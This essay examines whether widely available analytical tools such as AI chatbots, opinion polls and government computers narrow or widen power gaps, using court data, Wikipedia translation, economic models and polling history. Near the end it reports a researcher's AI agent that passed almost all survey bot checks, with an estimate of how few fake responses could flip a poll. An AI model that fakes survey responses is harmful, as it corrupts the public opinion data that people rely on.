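# Do Widely Available Analytical Tools Equalize Power or Favor Already-Capable Institutions?

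## The question, the two answers and three ways to measure a gap

An analytical tool is anything that turns information into estimates, forecasts or advice for a decision, such as an opinion poll, a spreadsheet, a satellite image or an AI assistant. Governments and large companies were the first to use many of these tools, which later became cheap enough for small firms, local groups and individuals. Scholars disagree about what happens then. One possible outcome is equalization, in which weaker actors catch up because they can now do what only stronger ones could do before. The other is reinforcement, in which stronger actors get more out of the same tool and pull further ahead.

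The American federal courts are a case that is still unfolding. Someone suing a former employer without a lawyer can ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT to draft the complaint, and the employer's law firm can buy the same chatbot. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined the records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people without lawyers appeared in roughly 11% of cases. In fiscal year 2025 the share reached 16.8%, and almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing up the facts is much of the work of filing. There was very little in patent and securities cases, which demand sustained expertise.

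Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49% more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025 than a year earlier. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, the court file in a case with a self-represented party held 38% more entries after 180 days than it did before chatbots. The increase was 23% in cases where everyone had a lawyer, so lawyers are writing more too, probably because they also use AI.

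Among cases that ended within 180 days, people without lawyers won outright less than 1% of the time, both before and after. The share of these cases that settled rose only slightly, from about 20% to 23%, but the number of settlements per quarter rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 because many more people were suing.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares complaints that bore signs of AI drafting with others from the same years. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest, and they showed no advantage in win rate. Perhaps a chatbot improves the legal language but leaves the facts as weak as they were, or perhaps easier drafting attracts people with weaker claims. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

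The court records also don't prove that chatbots caused the surge. Everyone got access at about the same time, so there is no group of courts without chatbots to compare against, and Shah and Levy say their evidence is descriptive. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* gives other reasons why people might go to court without a lawyer, including household debt of $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and federal agencies' retreat from enforcement that year. It also questions the reliability of the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI text. But that software flagged only one complaint in 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026, an increase that is hard to explain by false alarms. AI very likely plays some part, though it is unclear how large.

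### Two answers

The case for equalization starts from the barriers that keep weak actors out. Software that does a market analyst's work adds little to a company with ten analysts but much more to a company with none. Acar and Gvirtz (2024) argue in *GenAI Can Help Small Companies Level the Playing Field* that small businesses can now produce advertising and market intelligence at a fraction of the former cost. Shah and Levy similarly reason that a chatbot helps lawyers less than laypeople, because lawyers could already write an adequate legal complaint.

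The case for reinforcement is that a tool's benefits depend on what its user already has. Somebody has to check a translation program's drafts, and a forecast is worth more to a firm that can afford to act on it. On this view, a cheap tool helps already-capable users more than others. A similar argument applies to the makers of AI. MIT Sloan recounts an internal Google memo that predicted nimble developers working with open models would overtake the rich companies that pioneered the field. The researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes doubt this, because selling an AI product takes more than knowing how the model works.

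Evidence from Wikipedia bears on both arguments. In January 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, added Google Translate to the program that volunteer editors use to translate articles. Translation is a drafting aid more than an analytical tool, but the same question applies. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) covers 132 language editions, of which 78 got the new system at once, 12 got it later, and 42 did not get it during the study because Google did not support their languages. Where editors had the system, monthly output of translated articles eventually rose by 139%, and translations reached a wider spread of languages than before. But the best-resourced tenth of editions gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones and more than ten times as much as the smallest.

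Zhu and Walker found that differences in the quality of Google's translations across languages did not account for the pattern. They do not claim that an edition's size caused its gains, since large editions differ from small ones in many ways. Their explanation is that the tool eased the shortage of fluency in a second language but not the shortage of editors with time to review drafts. Supporters of the two answers can agree that a tool removes a barrier, but they disagree about whether it was the barrier that mattered most to the weak or whether another still holds them back.

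### What a user must bring to the tool

Economists call the things behind that further barrier complementary assets. The term comes from David Teece, who asked why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. According to *Going Headless?* (2026), he concluded that the profit tends to go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell the invention. The same reasoning applies to users of a tool, for whom a complementary asset is whatever else they must have to benefit from it. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

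Data is the clearest example. AI makes it easier for a scientist to write a paper, but it cannot supply data that nobody has collected. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes this point about scholars in lower-income countries who study local questions that have few records. Expertise is the ability to tell a good output from a bad one and put it to use, as when a lawyer notices that a well-written complaint lacks the fact its claim depends on.

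Compute means computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of compute a day to run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. Few small organizations could afford that much for every employee. *Going Headless?* classes compute as a generic asset that confers little advantage, because anyone can rent it. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) counts it among the inputs that favor richer actors. They disagree less than it seems, because anyone can rent some compute but only the well-funded can rent a lot. An advantage in compute therefore often comes from having more money.

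Money also matters in its own right. A chatbot may draft a complaint for free, but filing it in federal court costs $405 unless the court waives the fee. Cohen-Sasson found that as self-represented suits surged, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the newcomers were not mainly the poorest.

The last asset is authority to act. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes how health insurers use AI to deny care and how patients can use it to appeal. Even if the patient's software is as good as the insurer's, the insurer still makes the first decision, and the patient has to ask for another.

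### From access to power

"Widely available" runs together four steps that often come apart:

1. *Obtaining* the tool: being able to buy, download or borrow it.
2. *Using* it: taking it up in earnest for real work.
3. *Gaining* from it: ending up with better results than one would have had without it.
4. *Gaining power* from it: becoming better able to get one's way against a rival or counterpart.

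Many people who can get a chatbot do not use it for the task at hand. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits filed this year in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. That is fast uptake, but most of the suits still showed no visible signs of AI.

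Use does not guarantee a gain either. In JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small businesses, regular users of AI made about $47,000 more in their first year, but firms eight years old or more saw no gain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*). This result does not fit well with a simple version of reinforcement, since the established firms were the ones that did not benefit. But age is only a rough measure of strength, because an old corner shop may have less money and data than a new software company.

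The step from gain to power is the easiest to overlook, because many gains involve no opponent. When the French Wikipedia adds an article, the Lao edition loses nothing. In court, however, a better argument for one side hurts the other. If both sides improve at once, each may become more productive without becoming more powerful. Shah and Levy raise the possibility of an arms race in which each side files more documents, judges spend longer on every case, and no more disputes get resolved.

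### Ratio, absolute gap and contest share

Whether a gap has closed also depends on how one measures it. The ratio is one actor's output divided by the other's. The absolute gap is the difference between their outputs. The contest share is each actor's chance of winning when they compete.

A single change can narrow the gap by one of these measures and widen it by another. Suppose a forecasting program raises a small shop's sales by a larger percentage than a supermarket's. The ratio between their sales narrows, but the absolute gap may still grow because the supermarket's smaller percentage applies to much higher sales. Someone could then correctly report that the shop is catching up by the ratio or falling behind by the absolute gap. Zhu and Walker avoided this problem in their Wikipedia study by measuring gains both in articles and relative to each edition's size. The larger editions gained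 more on both measures.

Measuring contest share also requires knowing how the contest turns effort into victory. If the better bid always wins, a weak bidder can close nine-tenths of the gap and still lose every time. If luck or a judge's discretion plays a part, the same improvement will bring some wins. Formal economic models define these relations exactly.

Which measure to use depends on what is at stake. For a village that wants better harvests, its own output matters most, and a rich neighbor's larger gain may not harm it. For a plaintiff, a candidate or a trader, the contest share is usually the measure closest to power. Studies report contest share much less often than output, partly because output is easier to observe.

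### What each kind of study can show

A case history follows a tool or an institution through time. It can show how people came to use the tool, what else they needed and the order of events, and this evidence is often the best available on power. But neither a case history nor the court records, with their millions of cases, can show what would have happened without the tool.

In a survey, researchers ask many people or organizations which tools they use and how well they are doing. The results can show who has adopted a tool and whether adopters do better than others. It is hard to tell from a survey whether the tool is the reason, because well-run firms may adopt tools sooner and would have done well anyway.

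A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or place to separate cause from coincidence. The Wikipedia study is one, because Google's list of supported languages, which individual editions did not control, determined which editions got the system. The method can reveal effects on whole communities at work, provided that the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. It is less useful for explaining why some gained more than others, because no similar accident determined which editors each edition had.

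In a randomized trial, a lottery decides who gets the tool, so the tool most likely caused any later difference between the groups. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a trial in which AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people on a set task. Everyone with the AI had equal access and some basic instruction. This kind of trial therefore doesn't measure who would otherwise have obtained the tool or made the effort to use it, and it ends before anyone has to compete.

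## Economic models of who gains from a shared tool

The idea of complementary assets grew out of cases in which inventors lost out. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional pictures of the body, to the United States in 1973. It lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was the first to sell canned cola and diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets instead of the inventor. His later revision of the article, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, describes both cases and explains the reasoning behind them.

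To profit from an invention, a company needs manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service as well as know-how. If a patent or a secret protects the invention, as secrecy protects the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, the inventor has time to build or buy these other assets. Without such protection, rivals soon have the same know-how, and success depends on who can get the other assets on good terms. Teece's example of an invention that is almost impossible to protect is the simplex algorithm, an analytical tool that anyone can use to calculate the best use of limited resources.

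Generic assets, such as a factory that can make running shoes, don't protect anyone's profit. Specialized assets are tied to the invention, and a company that builds them can't easily recover its money if the plan fails. Specialized assets matter little while companies are still trying out different designs. Once one design becomes standard, companies compete more on price, and large-scale production and distribution become critical.

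If every firm can run the same algorithm, the algorithm can't be the reason one of them earns more. This conclusion assumes that everyone can get the tool equally easily and that the assets it needs are scarce. It also leaves out the possibility that the tool equalizes power by replacing an asset that only strong actors used to have. A fuller theory has to specify which abilities a tool replaces and which it makes more valuable.

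### Skill, judgment and the value of a tool

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) built a model around this distinction. They separate implementation skill, the ability to carry out a task once it is clear what to do, from two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see what is worth doing, and payoff judgment is the ability to tell which action fits a given situation.

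A designer works on a product in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ, which measures her opportunity judgment. If she spots one, she carries it out, earns a net gain M (the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort), and begins another round. If she spots nothing, the work ends.

Let V be the expected value of the whole process at the start of a round. With probability γ, she gains M and is then back where she started, in a position worth V:

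V = γ(M + V)

Subtracting γV from both sides gives V(1 − γ) = γM, and therefore:

V = γM/(1 − γ)

The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is the average number of improvements she makes before her ideas run out. It equals 1 when γ is 0.5, 4 when γ is 0.8 and 9 when γ is 0.9. Among people with good judgment, a small difference in γ therefore makes a large difference to the result.

A tool such as design software raises M by making each improvement easier to carry out or more valuable. The designer puts in less effort than before, since the software does part of the work. She is still better off, because she could have gained from the tool while keeping up her old effort, and she would choose to work less only if that left her at least as well off.

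The tool's benefit to her is the rise in M multiplied by the number of improvements she finds. If M rises by 1, someone with a γ of 0.8 gains 4 and someone with a γ of 0.5 gains 1. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call the tool a complement to opportunity judgment, because more of one makes the other more valuable. The tool substitutes for implementation skill, in the sense that it helps a skilled designer less than a clumsy one, because the skilled designer could already make the software's calculations and drawings quickly.

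Payoff judgment is less clear-cut. When a doctor uses AI for diagnosis, a correct diagnosis helps only if the doctor can identify a treatment and has the authority to prescribe it. If the AI makes correct diagnoses more common, doctors with good payoff judgment gain the most from it. But people also put in less effort when they have a tool. If their effort falls so far that they succeed less often than before, they have fewer chances to use payoff judgment, and the tool is worth less to people with good payoff judgment. The tool therefore complements payoff judgment only if the success rate rises despite the drop in effort.

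### One example measured three ways

Suppose A is a large firm with γ = 0.8 and M = 2, and B is a small one with γ = 0.5 and M = 1. A finds four improvements on average, worth 2 each, so its V is 8. B finds one improvement on average, worth 1, so its V is 1. Then both firms get a tool that raises M to 3. In another version, the tool works well only with private data. A has plenty of it and B has little, so M becomes 6 for A and 1.5 for B.

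| | V for A | V for B | Ratio | Absolute gap | A's contest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.89 |
| Shared tool | 12 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Tool that needs private data | 24 | 1.5 | 16 | 22.5 | 0.94 |

With the shared tool, B's output triples while A's rises by half. The ratio of A's output to B's halves, and B's chance of winning a contest rises from 11% to 20%, but B is further behind in absolute terms. The ratio cannot fall below 4 however good the tool becomes, as long as both firms get the same M, because A still finds four improvements for every one of B's. The absolute gap grows by 3 each time M rises by 1.

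The contest share in the table is A's output divided by the total, V_A/(V_A + V_B). Under this rule, a firm with 80% of the output wins 80% of the time, and the share depends only on the ratio of the two outputs. If the firm with the higher output always won, the shared tool would not change the outcome.

The private data reverses the result. B still produces 50% more than it did without any tool, but it has lost power. The ratio is now twice what it was at the start, and B's chance of winning has fallen to about 6%.

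All these figures depend on the tool leaving γ unchanged, as Agrawal and colleagues assume in their basic model. That assumption is reasonable for design software, which only follows instructions, but less so for a chatbot that can propose the next improvement. If such a tool raised B's γ to 0.8 and both firms had the same M, they would end up equal.

### Why a gap may narrow and then widen

A weaker tool that lifted B's M to 2 and did nothing for A would have shrunk the absolute gap from 7 to 6, whereas the better tool widens it. Agrawal and colleagues found that the same thing can happen across a whole workforce as a tool improves.

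To get exact results, they assume a particular formula for the net gain from each improvement. In simplified notation, it is:

M = ks + θ/s

Here s is the worker's implementation skill, θ (theta) is the quality of the tool, and k is a constant that reflects payoff judgment and the value of a successful improvement. The tool's contribution, θ/s, is twice as large for a worker with half the skill, who would have needed twice the effort to do what the tool now does. In this formula, the whole benefit is saved effort, and each improvement is exactly as likely to succeed as before, so a study that scored only the finished work would miss the benefit.

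The table below applies the formula, with k set to 8, to four workers who differ in skill and in how many improvements they find on average.

| Skill | Improvements found | No tool (θ = 0) | Modest tool (θ = 1) | Better tool (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | | 10.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
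| Standard deviation divided by the average | | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Without the tool, a skilled worker produces twice as much value as an unskilled one with the same judgment. With the better tool, the skilled worker produces only a quarter more. But workers who find five improvements use the tool more often than those who find three, so differences in judgment matter more as the tool gets better. Absolute inequality, measured by the standard deviation, falls at first and then rises. Inequality relative to the average falls throughout, so the later rise doesn't show up in ratios.

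The first phase, in which the spread narrows, occurs only if differences in skill are large enough compared with differences in judgment. If everyone is equally skilled, a better tool widens the spread from the start. Agrawal and colleagues also describe the spread falling and then rising among workers with identical judgment, but the rise begins only after the formula gives the least skilled workers a negative amount of effort, which is impossible. The second phase therefore depends on differences in judgment.

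They suggest that AI may still be in the first phase, because most workplace studies so far find that it helps weaker workers more. They suggest that computers, which widened pay gaps, have reached the second. This is a conjecture, since hardly any study measures skill and judgment separately. The closest they found is a trial at a university debating contest, where an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer and stronger ones better at refutation.

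### AI that advises and AI that works alone

Agrawal and colleagues expect full automation to be difficult, because someone has to specify an automated system's judgment in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) instead assume in their main model that an AI agent can do anything a person with the same knowledge can do.

In this model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve, from 0 to 1. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who take on problems as they come, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems that workers cannot solve. Each request for help takes some of a solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. If workers can solve 60% of their problems and each request takes half of a solver's available time, five workers make two requests on average, which keeps one solver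 fully busy.

AI then enters the model as a large supply of agents with identical knowledge. Autonomous AI can serve as a worker or solver. Non-autonomous AI can only give advice, like a programming assistant that suggests code for a human to accept or reject.

Autonomous AI favors the most knowledgeable people. An expert can leave routine work to AI agents and spend all her time on the problems they can't solve. The agents are also cheap to rent. Before AI, human workers earned more in a team than they could have earned alone, because experts needed them for the routine work. AI agents are so plentiful that some have to work alone, so an agent rents for only what it would produce by itself.

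How autonomous AI affects the least knowledgeable people depends on how much it knows. If it knows little, it competes with them for routine work, and the best experts switch from supervising them to supervising AI agents. If it knows enough, it can solve problems for them, and they gain too. People whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always lose, because the agents are perfect substitutes for them.

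The least knowledgeable workers gain the most from AI that can only give advice. It can't take their jobs, and it gives them answers that they previously had to get from an expert. It is also cheaper than autonomous AI because it can't work on its own, so the workers it helps keep more of the benefit. Experts do worse under this restriction because they have no AI workers to take over routine tasks and must compete with AI in giving advice. A law that confined AI to an advisory role would therefore reduce inequality, but it would also reduce total output.

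Ide and Talamàs think this contrast explains why the evidence conflicts. The trials in which AI narrowed gaps mostly resemble the advisory case, while some labor-market studies in which skilled workers gained resemble the basic autonomous case. Most real products fall between the two.

Besides autonomy, the results depend on the assumptions that computing power is abundant and that every firm can rent the same AI on equal terms. These assumptions rule out any advantage from money or from access to better AI. The economic model also can't show whether strong organizations gain, because it covers gains to people, and competition leaves every firm with zero profit. Experts receive their gains as pay, so a bank or ministry that employs many of them would benefit only if it could keep some of that gain.

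### When a seller of data restricts access

A seller may limit a tool's availability because it prefers to have fewer customers. In *Data and Inequality*, Groh (2026) studies a company with a monopoly on data that lets firms predict their own profitability. In the model, firms must rent machinery before they know how well business will go, but they can hire workers later. A firm with data learns its prospects first, so it rents the right amount of machinery.

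The data is worth less to each firm when more firms have it, because informed firms bid up the price of the machinery or labor they rely on. The seller may therefore earn more by restricting access. Suppose 100 firms would each pay 10 for the data, but 60 of them would each pay 20 if the other 40 had to go without. Selling to all 100 would bring in 1,000, while selling to only 60 would bring in 1,200.

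Whether the seller profits more from selling the data to every firm or restricting access depends on how easily machinery can replace labor. When machinery can replace labor moderately well, the data keeps most of its value as it spreads, so the seller serves everyone. The seller restricts access when machinery and labor are strong complements, like trucks and drivers, or strong substitutes. With strong complements, firms without the data all hold the same amount of machinery, so the most profitable ones have too little and the least profitable have too much. As the data spreads, firms correct this mismatch and wages rise. Firms with the data depend more on labor, so the higher wages take away much of their advantage. Restricting access keeps wages lower and the data valuable.

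Firms that buy the data end up no better off than firms that don't, because the seller charges the full difference in profit. The seller keeps the gain, much as one would expect from Teece's argument.

Groh cites strong evidence that capital and labor are complements in practice and concludes that market power over data may harm workers. But the result holds only for strong complements, and the model doesn't specify how strong they must be, so ordinary complements may not be enough. The model also assumes that all firms start out identical, so it can't be used to determine whether a seller would favor large customers over small ones.

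### Who can tell when the AI is wrong

People who use the same AI may still come to differ more in skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who use an AI that sometimes fails. Effort builds their skill, which otherwise decays. More skilled people are better at telling whether the AI's output is good, and those with no skill do no better than chance.

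If an AI succeeds 80% of the time, and doing the work oneself is worthwhile only when the AI is more likely than not to have failed, a novice who can't tell good output from bad will always rely on the AI, because the risk of failure always looks like 20%. An expert who recognizes every failure will do the work in the 20% of cases the AI gets wrong, and so keeps practicing while the novice stops. Over time, the population can split into a high-skill group and a low-skill group, with fewer people in between.

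The result depends on the link between skill and the ability to check output. If everyone could check equally well, skill levels would cluster around a single peak. Aouad and colleagues prove only that the split can occur for a simple production formula and some rates of skill decay, and in some cases only if the AI is proficient enough.

Agrawal and colleagues describe a gap that widens as the tool improves and people's abilities stay fixed, whereas here the tool stays the same and people's abilities change. A trial lasting a few hours could show that AI helps novices most but miss the later loss of skill. A more capable AI can also lower productivity in the long run if people lose more from practicing less than they gain from the better assistance. Aouad and colleagues suggest training people to evaluate AI output, which might help weak users more than a better tool would.

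### When coordination favors one large firm

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines how AI could change the size of firms. It distinguishes an agent's competence (how well it performs tasks) from its coordination (how well it works with others). A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members also spend more time in meetings and lose more information in handoffs. At some size, adding another worker lowers the average output per worker.

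In their illustrative example, the size at which output per worker peaks is:

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination of the firm's members. If c is 0.75, the best size is 6. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and to 174 at 0.99. At higher values of c than 1 there is no best size, and output per worker keeps growing as the firm does. Competence doesn't appear in the formula. More competent workers produce more in a firm of any size, but for a given mix of workers they don't make a larger firm more efficient than a smaller one.

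Human firms can't grow without limit, because attention is scarce, much knowledge is hard to pass on, and employees have their own career interests. Copies of one AI model may escape these limits, since they can share their complete working state and pursue the same goal. If AI coordination passes a certain threshold, one giant firm ends up producing almost all the output in a very large market. Below that threshold, each firm's share of output shrinks toward zero as the market grows.

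Every firm in this model can rent the same AI at the same price, so the concentration doesn't require private data or privileged access. It depends on whether AI coordination is good enough for returns to keep increasing with size, and whether demand is large enough to absorb the output. The giant firm doesn't earn excess profit, because a rival could replace it by offering everyone a better deal. In practice, this threat might be weak, because a newcomer would have to match the giant's size very quickly. If so, the giant could turn its size into power.

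In the model, the value of a human skill also depends on what AI lacks. In the example, when AI becomes more competent than any human but coordinates no better than before, human coordinators earn more than specialists, though both earn less than they did without AI. When AI coordination improves instead, some coordinators lose their jobs.

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think current AI models still coordinate poorly. They cite 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and a September 2026 interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. They describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, and expect regulation, competition among AI providers and capacity limits to hold back any single firm. Even past the threshold, human firms can survive in smaller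 markets, where demand is too low for a very large firm to exploit its advantage.

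## Case histories: opinion polls, government computing and spreadsheets

An economic model has to assume what each side owns at the start. Opinion polls, government computers and spreadsheets are old enough for historians and political scientists to find out what each side owned and who gained most.

### Polls as an answer to pressure groups

Before the 1930s, American politicians judged public opinion by reading newspapers, opening letters from voters and listening to people who claimed to speak for large groups. The magazine *Literary Digest* also ran a huge mail-in poll before presidential elections, which predicted five winners in a row before getting the 1936 result wrong. George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley got it right that year while polling only a small fraction as many people, as Igo (2006) recounts in *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*. By 1940, Gallup's newspaper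 reports were reaching an estimated 8 million people.

George Gallup and Saul Rae set out the democratic case for polling in *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940). Gallup described lobbies and political machines as "minorities representing themselves as the majority", and he thought regular polls would let the majority answer them. If he was right, polls would equalize power between organized groups and everyone else.

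The political scientist Sidney Verba later explained why a random sample might do this. Taking part in politics requires money, time and skill. *The Citizen as Respondent* (Verba, 1996) draws on survey data in which about 90% of people with advanced education and professional jobs planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with around 5% of workers with a high school education and lower-status jobs. Answering a poll requires almost none of these resources, because the pollster finds the respondent and asks the questions.

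Verba compared people on AFDC, a welfare program for poor families, with people on Social Security, the public pension system. AFDC recipients were more than twice as likely to report serious trouble paying for food, housing or health care. But three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their program. An official who listened only to active citizens would hear much more from the group with less need.

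Some people who keep quiet have the resources to speak. Opponents of abortion devoted 58% of their political activity to that issue, compared with 11% for supporters of abortion rights, although the supporters were better educated and more active overall. Verba thought it reasonable for officials to give extra weight to people who care more. He considered the case for polls strongest where people stay silent because they can't make themselves heard.

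The early polls did not give everyone an equal voice. Gallup mainly wanted to predict elections, so he sampled each part of the population in proportion to the votes it usually cast. He deliberately included fewer women, Black Americans and Southerners because they voted at lower rates. Igo also notes that Gallup and Roper made most of their money from market research, and that their opinion polls had to please newspapers and other corporate buyers.

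Verba acknowledged that answering a poll takes almost no resources but running one is expensive. Wealthy groups can decide when to poll and what to ask, and publish only the results they like. He still preferred a world with polls, because leaders who follow the political wind would do so without them, and the wind would then blow "more likely from the better parts of town".

### How better information weakened the unions

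Benjamin Ginsberg's *The Captive Public* (1986) is much more pessimistic. Its chapter on polling, which appeared in French as *Les sondages et la transformation de l'opinion publique* (Ginsberg, 2001), argues that polls changed public opinion in four ways.

People once had to spend effort to make their views public, so those who spoke up tended to care a great deal. A poll removes that effort and mixes their views with those of people who hardly care, which makes the public look more permissive. Governments also used to learn about discontent from strikes or riots, whereas a poll can warn them before people act on it. Polls go directly to individuals, bypassing the leaders of unions and other groups. Pollsters also choose the subjects. In 1970, a year of about forty outbreaks of racial violence, the national Gallup poll devoted two of its 162 questions to race relations.

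Ginsberg thinks working-class organizations lost the most from polling. Their local officials met voters in bars and at ball games, and so knew more about ordinary people's opinions than wealthier rivals did. Polls gave those rivals another way to learn these opinions. Many early sponsors of polls were conservative newspapers, including the *Chicago Tribune*, which polled some 14,000 factory workers before the 1896 election and reported that 80% favored the Republican, William McKinley.

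In 1947 union leaders fought the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted union activities. Polls suggested that union members were much less worried about it than their leaders and would not base their votes on it. Ginsberg argues that these findings encouraged members of Congress from strongly unionized areas to support the bill and then to override President Truman's veto.

Polling equalized knowledge but, if Ginsberg is right, it also reinforced power. The unions' familiarity with workers was one of the few advantages they had over a stronger side, and polling made it less scarce. By contrast, a chatbot that does a lawyer's drafting replaces an advantage of the strong.

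The labor example is inconclusive. Republicans had won both houses of Congress the previous year, so the act might well have passed without polls. Ginsberg also accepts that polls described workers' opinions more accurately than union leaders did. Whether workers lost power along with their leaders depends on why so many of them seemed unconcerned. Gallup's argument holds if they had considered the act and didn't mind it, but if they needed a union to explain its effects and organize a response, a poll that bypassed the union left them weaker.

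### Published polls and private polls

A poll published in a newspaper informs both sides of a dispute, while a private poll informs only the side that paid for it. Suppose a president can defend a bill as a way to create jobs or as a way to reduce crime, and a poll shows that the first argument persuades 55% of voters and the second 45%. If the poll is private, opponents don't know which argument to rebut and may prepare for the wrong one. The president can also publish the result on jobs and withhold the result of a question that went badly. As in Groh's model of a data seller, the information is worth more to its owner when others don't have it.

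Published polls can restrain powerful people. According to Pew Research Center (2009), Jimmy Carter was the first president to face constant media polling, as every president since has. In 1999 Republican leaders in Congress cited letters and phone calls as evidence that the public wanted Bill Clinton removed from office. National polls showed the opposite, and almost every commentator believed the polls, as Ginsberg himself recalls in *The Perils of Polling*. This is close to what Gallup had promised. Ginsberg adds that George W. Bush kept troops in Iraq in 2005 and 2006 while his ratings fell, so even a well-known poll result doesn't force a president to act.

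The private side of polling took much longer to become known because the evidence was in White House files. In *The Rise of Presidential Polling*, Jacobs and Shapiro (1995) used archives and interviews with former officials to trace what they call a "public opinion apparatus". It grew out of John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign and expanded under Lyndon Johnson and especially Richard Nixon. The White House gathered the polling data centrally and ran large public relations operations alongside it.

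Nixon's staff paid for polls through the Republican National Committee and private donors, some of them secret, and restricted the results even within the White House. H. R. Haldeman, the chief of staff, once refused to let another senior aide, Charles Colson, see a poll.

Lawrence Jacobs and James Druckman extended this research to Ronald Reagan in their book *Who Governs?*. They compared private polls and confidential memos with the policies of Johnson, Nixon and Reagan. According to MinnPost (2015), Jacobs and Druckman concluded that as presidents polled more, they used the results to manipulate the public instead of adopting the policies with the widest support.

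Memos are good evidence of what a president's staff intended, but weaker evidence that their plans worked. Johnson gave up on a second full term partly because opinion had turned against him, and Nixon resigned. No one can know how either would have fared without private polls. Researchers later tested the effect of poll results more directly by giving them to some legislators and not others.

Public and private polls were never clearly separate. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Polls, Pols* (1996) describes how the public pollsters Louis Harris and the Gallup organization shared information with presidents and welcomed survey questions from the White House. Harris and George Gallup Jr. defended this as a public service available to any president who asked. A president could therefore influence the questions in a supposedly independent poll, which the president's critics could not easily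 do.

Private groups with enough money can use polls in the same way. Ginsberg describes a coalition that spent several years polling and advertising against the federal estate tax, which it renamed the "death tax". The tax affected about the richest 2% of Americans, but after the campaign 77% of people in one poll thought it affected everyone. Congress voted to repeal it in 2001, with public support.

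### AI models as survey respondents

AI might let groups without much money run their own polls. A researcher asks a language model to answer poll questions as a particular person would, for instance a 60-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. Each answer costs a few cents at most.

So far, AI-generated answers are a poor substitute for asking people. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, gave an AI model people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions and used it to predict each person's answers to new ones. Across 19 studies, the average correlation between the predictions and the real answers was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The model was better at imitating people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate, so it may misrepresent the people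 Verba hoped polls would reach.

Combining AI with a smaller real survey works better. A researcher can ask real people and their simulated counterparts the same questions, calculate the AI's average error, and subtract it from the AI's estimate for the whole population. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Krsteski and colleagues found that simulation alone produced biases of 24% to 86%, and that this kind of correction brought the bias below 5%. The gain was modest, equivalent at best to 14% more human respondents. Newer models may imitate people better, but they can't reflect how opinion has shifted since their training unless someone gives them recent data.

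AI may also make cheap online polls less trustworthy, which would make real respondents more valuable. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the checks that survey companies use to catch careless or automated answers. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in major national polls before the 2024 presidential election. A large polling organization can afford to recruit people by mail and confirm who they are, but a neighborhood group that relies on a cheap online panel probably can't.

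### Who gained from computers in city hall

By the mid-1970s, more than 90% of city governments in American cities with over 50,000 people used computers, so researchers at the University of California, Irvine, could ask who inside those governments gained from computing.

*Technology and Urban Management* (Dutton and Kraemer, 1977) reports on questionnaires sent to 403 cities and 310 counties. About 80% of the cities and 70% of the counties replied. Among chief executives, such as mayors and city managers, 43% received computer reports from their departments often or very often, and 56% said their staff often used computer information in reports. Local legislators used computer information less.

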